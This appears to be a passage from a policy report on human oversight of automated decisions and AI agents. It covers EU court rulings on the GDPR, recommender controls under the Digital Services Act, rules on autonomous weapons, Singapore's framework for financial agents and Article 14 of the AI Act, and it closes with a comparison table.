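In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted Article 22 broadly in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about someone who was then refused a loan. It argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract.

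Otherwise applicants could have been left without an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score and the agency could have refused to explain on the ground that the lender had made the formal decision. The ruling also means that an organisation can't rely on job titles to show that people make its decisions. If its records show that staff refuse nearly everyone with a low score, a court may conclude that the score determines the outcome.

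### Explaining a refusal

People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15 of the GDPR. The Court explained what this means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

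The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

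The lender could tell the woman who scored 612 that its cut-off was 620, that its records lacked her recent pay rise, and that she would have scored 625 with the rise included. She could then see what to correct without understanding the model. A lender can produce this kind of explanation even for a neural network by changing one input and running the case again.

An organisation that explains an opaque model with a simpler rule fitted to its decisions may not be describing what was "actually applied", because the rule and the model can differ. A lender should therefore rerun an application through the model itself with a higher income before telling the applicant that earning more would have helped.

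Dun & Bradstreet had also invoked trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that considers some information secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude access as a general rule when trade secrets are at stake, as an Austrian provision had done.

These rights belong to the applicant. The loan officer who supervises the model needs more information than the applicant does, including how often the model is wrong and for which applicants, and neither judgment addresses that need.

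### Why later review may not be enough

Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a person in the loop, whereas they see the oversight in Article 14 of the AI Act as a form of on-the-loop supervision. An organisation can therefore supervise a system well under the AI Act and still make decisions "solely" by automated means under the GDPR.

If a system sends out refusals in the morning and an officer reviews them that afternoon, nobody contributed to the refusals when they took effect. The officer may reverse some of them, but Article 22 lists human intervention among the safeguards for automated decisions. If the possibility of intervention alone took a decision outside the article, people would lose the article's protection as soon as an organisation provided that safeguard.

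Periodic and advance oversight have a similar problem. If a person's choice of the lender's cut-off counted as human involvement in each decision, Article 22 would hardly ever apply, because people choose settings for almost every automated system.

A veto window is a harder case. If the lender holds refusals overnight and an officer properly examines each one, she can reasonably claim to have taken part in the decisions. But if she opens only 50 out of 1,000, the other 950 still look fully automated. Neither judgment concerned a veto window, so relying on a veto window would be a legal risk for the lender.

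Human involvement must also be more than a token gesture, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court found that the company hadn't shown their part to be much more than symbolic.

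If an organisation makes too many decisions for people to examine properly, its more reliable option is to accept that Article 22 applies, check that one of the exceptions covers its decisions, and provide the safeguards. On-the-loop supervision then helps it meet its duties but doesn't remove them.

### Feeds that users can change

The Digital Services Act gives users a little control over recommender systems, which decide which posts, videos or products to show each person. These systems make far too many choices for anyone to approve. Under Article 27, online platforms other than small ones must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options for changing those parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch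 between them at any time, directly from the feed.

Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A user can therefore switch to a feed of the newest posts, for instance, but has no right to adjust how much weight the platform gives to her past clicks. Smaller platforms don't have to offer a version without profiling, since Article 27 doesn't require any platform to offer options.

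A Dutch case showed that such a choice is of little use if it doesn't last. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram made the feed without profiling hard to find and switched users back to the profiled one. On 2 October 2025, shortly before the Dutch general election, a judge at the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice easy to reach and to preserve it when users moved around or reopened the app. The judge set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal. The order covered only users in the Netherlands and came from summary proceedings, which are faster and less thorough than a full trial.

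The European Commission has also enforced these duties. In June 2025 it made legally binding a set of commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender system. In February 2026 it opened proceedings against another shopping platform, Shein, partly over how Shein explains its recommendations.

The Act treats decisions to remove posts or suspend accounts differently. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain about such a decision and bars platforms from settling complaints by automated means alone. A platform can therefore remove a post automatically within seconds, as long as qualified staff supervise the handling of any complaint. This is one of the few rules that explicitly combine a fast automated decision with human review afterwards.

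### Weapons under an operator's supervision

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous weapons. The 2023 version changed the term "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". It defines operator-supervised weapons as autonomous weapons designed so that operators can intervene and stop engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur, including when the weapon fails.

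That definition includes a form of the timing condition, because it isn't met if an operator can only stop the weapon too late. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Commanders can limit an engagement in advance to a certain time and area. If the weapon can't keep to those limits, it must end the engagement or prompt an operator for further input.

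But the directive doesn't require every autonomous weapon to have such an operator. Its general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has described "appropriate" as flexible. That judgement can mean deciding when and where to use a weapon that then picks its own targets.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some operator-supervised weapons don't, including those that defend occupied bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, such as by missiles. The exemption makes sense because nobody could approve each shot in time, but it removes a layer of review from weapons like the C-RAM gun, whose operator reportedly had half a second to veto a shot. For these weapons, people have to exercise most of their useful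 judgement when they choose the settings, which is where the criteria for Patriot went wrong.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful arms. Its review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without committing to binding rules. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rule book, but the conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

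Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will develop an instrument over two years and may recommend making it a binding protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee a month earlier.

The experts had agreed in September on a description of the weapons concerned. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes it as covering systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. It argues that "capable" makes the description very broad, since it might take in sensors that could contribute to an attack. Read literally, the description also includes a supervised weapon whose operator can veto each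 shot, because the weapon can fire when the operator does nothing. It might even include a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode, because the battery can fire by itself once somebody changes the mode.

The September text also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, regards this as a serious weakening. Losing traceability would matter most after a mistake, because investigators can't establish why a weapon selected its target if nobody had to keep a record.

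### Singapore's framework for financial agents

Financial regulators have begun to write rules for agents that act without a person watching each step. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, has a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime. In The Business Times, Pan describes it as guidance on authorising an agent's actions, recording them and escalating them for human review. It complements guidelines in which MAS asks financial institutions to match their controls to their risks and their use of AI.

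Authorisation must come before an action, whereas a record lets someone examine the action later. A bank might let an agent gather documents without asking but require it to consult a person before making a large transfer to a new recipient. This resembles the £50 limit on the refund agent, where software enforces the rule and a person handles the exceptions.

Changing an agent's authority may be harder than setting it. When Pan asked an executive at a large international bank whether staff could adjust an agent's permissions on the spot, the executive called it a difficult question that needed more analysis. Pan writes that people still revise policies far more slowly than agents act. A bank can prepare by agreeing on stricter limits beforehand, so that in an emergency staff only have to switch to them.

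### Working supervision or a person on duty

All these rules leave room for argument about whether supervision has to work or merely has to exist. Article 14 of the AI Act is the most important case, and it hasn't been enforced yet because it doesn't apply until December 2027.

The wording gives good reason to think that a person's presence isn't enough. People must be able to oversee the system "effectively", and oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The deployer must choose people with competence and authority and support them. Baum and Laux therefore argue that a person in a position to intervene satisfies the law only if she is also prepared for the task and able to do it. European courts have taken a similar approach in other areas. In the SCHUFA, Uber and Meta cases, judges looked at what happened in practice and gave little weight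 to a decision-maker or setting that existed only on paper.

Article 14 mostly requires providers to make oversight possible. It sets no minimum rate for detecting errors, and a provider can't control how tired or busy a customer's staff are. For example, a supervisor must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people who know about it still suffer from it. A provider could put a warning on the screen, train the staff and document both, and supervisors might still miss most errors.

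There are reasonable arguments for writing the law this way. An inspector can check a stop button before a system goes on sale, but measuring how many errors people catch requires months of real use and an agreed right answer for every test case. A single minimum rate for catching errors wouldn't suit both a hiring tool and a medical device, and companies could reach it by telling supervisors to override almost everything.

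An organisation may satisfy the law without learning whether anyone is protected. Green criticises oversight policies in general for this. The EDPS warns that rules based on overly simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. It proposes a more demanding idea of "effective" oversight, which must have a tangible positive effect on outcomes, though it says it is not interpreting the law.

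The most plausible reading of Article 14 lies between these positions. It requires a real ability to catch and correct errors, but it doesn't guarantee a result. A deployer whose supervisor missed one error could still have complied. A deployer whose logs showed 2,000 alerts a day and two people to read them would be much harder to defend. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require seeded faults or rehearsed stops, but they are probably the best evidence an organisation could offer that its supervisors have the listed abilities.

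### The rules compared

| Rule | What people must be able to see | Who sees it | What they can change | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The system's abilities, limits and anomalies, and how to interpret its output | Supervisors whom the deployer appoints | They can disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Before or after a decision takes effect |
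| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The logic actually applied to their data, in understandable form | The person whom the decision affects | She can contest the decision and obtain human intervention | Usually after the decision, unless a person takes a meaningful part beforehand |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | The main parameters of the recommender system and any options | Users of the platform | They can choose among the options, including one without profiling on very large platforms | At any time, for later recommendations |
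| US Directive 3000.09, operator-supervised weapons | The weapon's status, through controls that are easy to understand | Trained operators | They can intervene, end an engagement and switch functions off | Before unacceptable damage occurs |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No binding rule yet | No binding rule yet | No binding rule yet | Experts have until 2028 to develop an instrument |
| MAS framework for agents | Records of what agents did, and the cases they escalate | Reviewers at the financial institution | They can decide escalated cases, within controls that the institution sets according to risk | Authorisation comes before the action, and records allow review afterwards |
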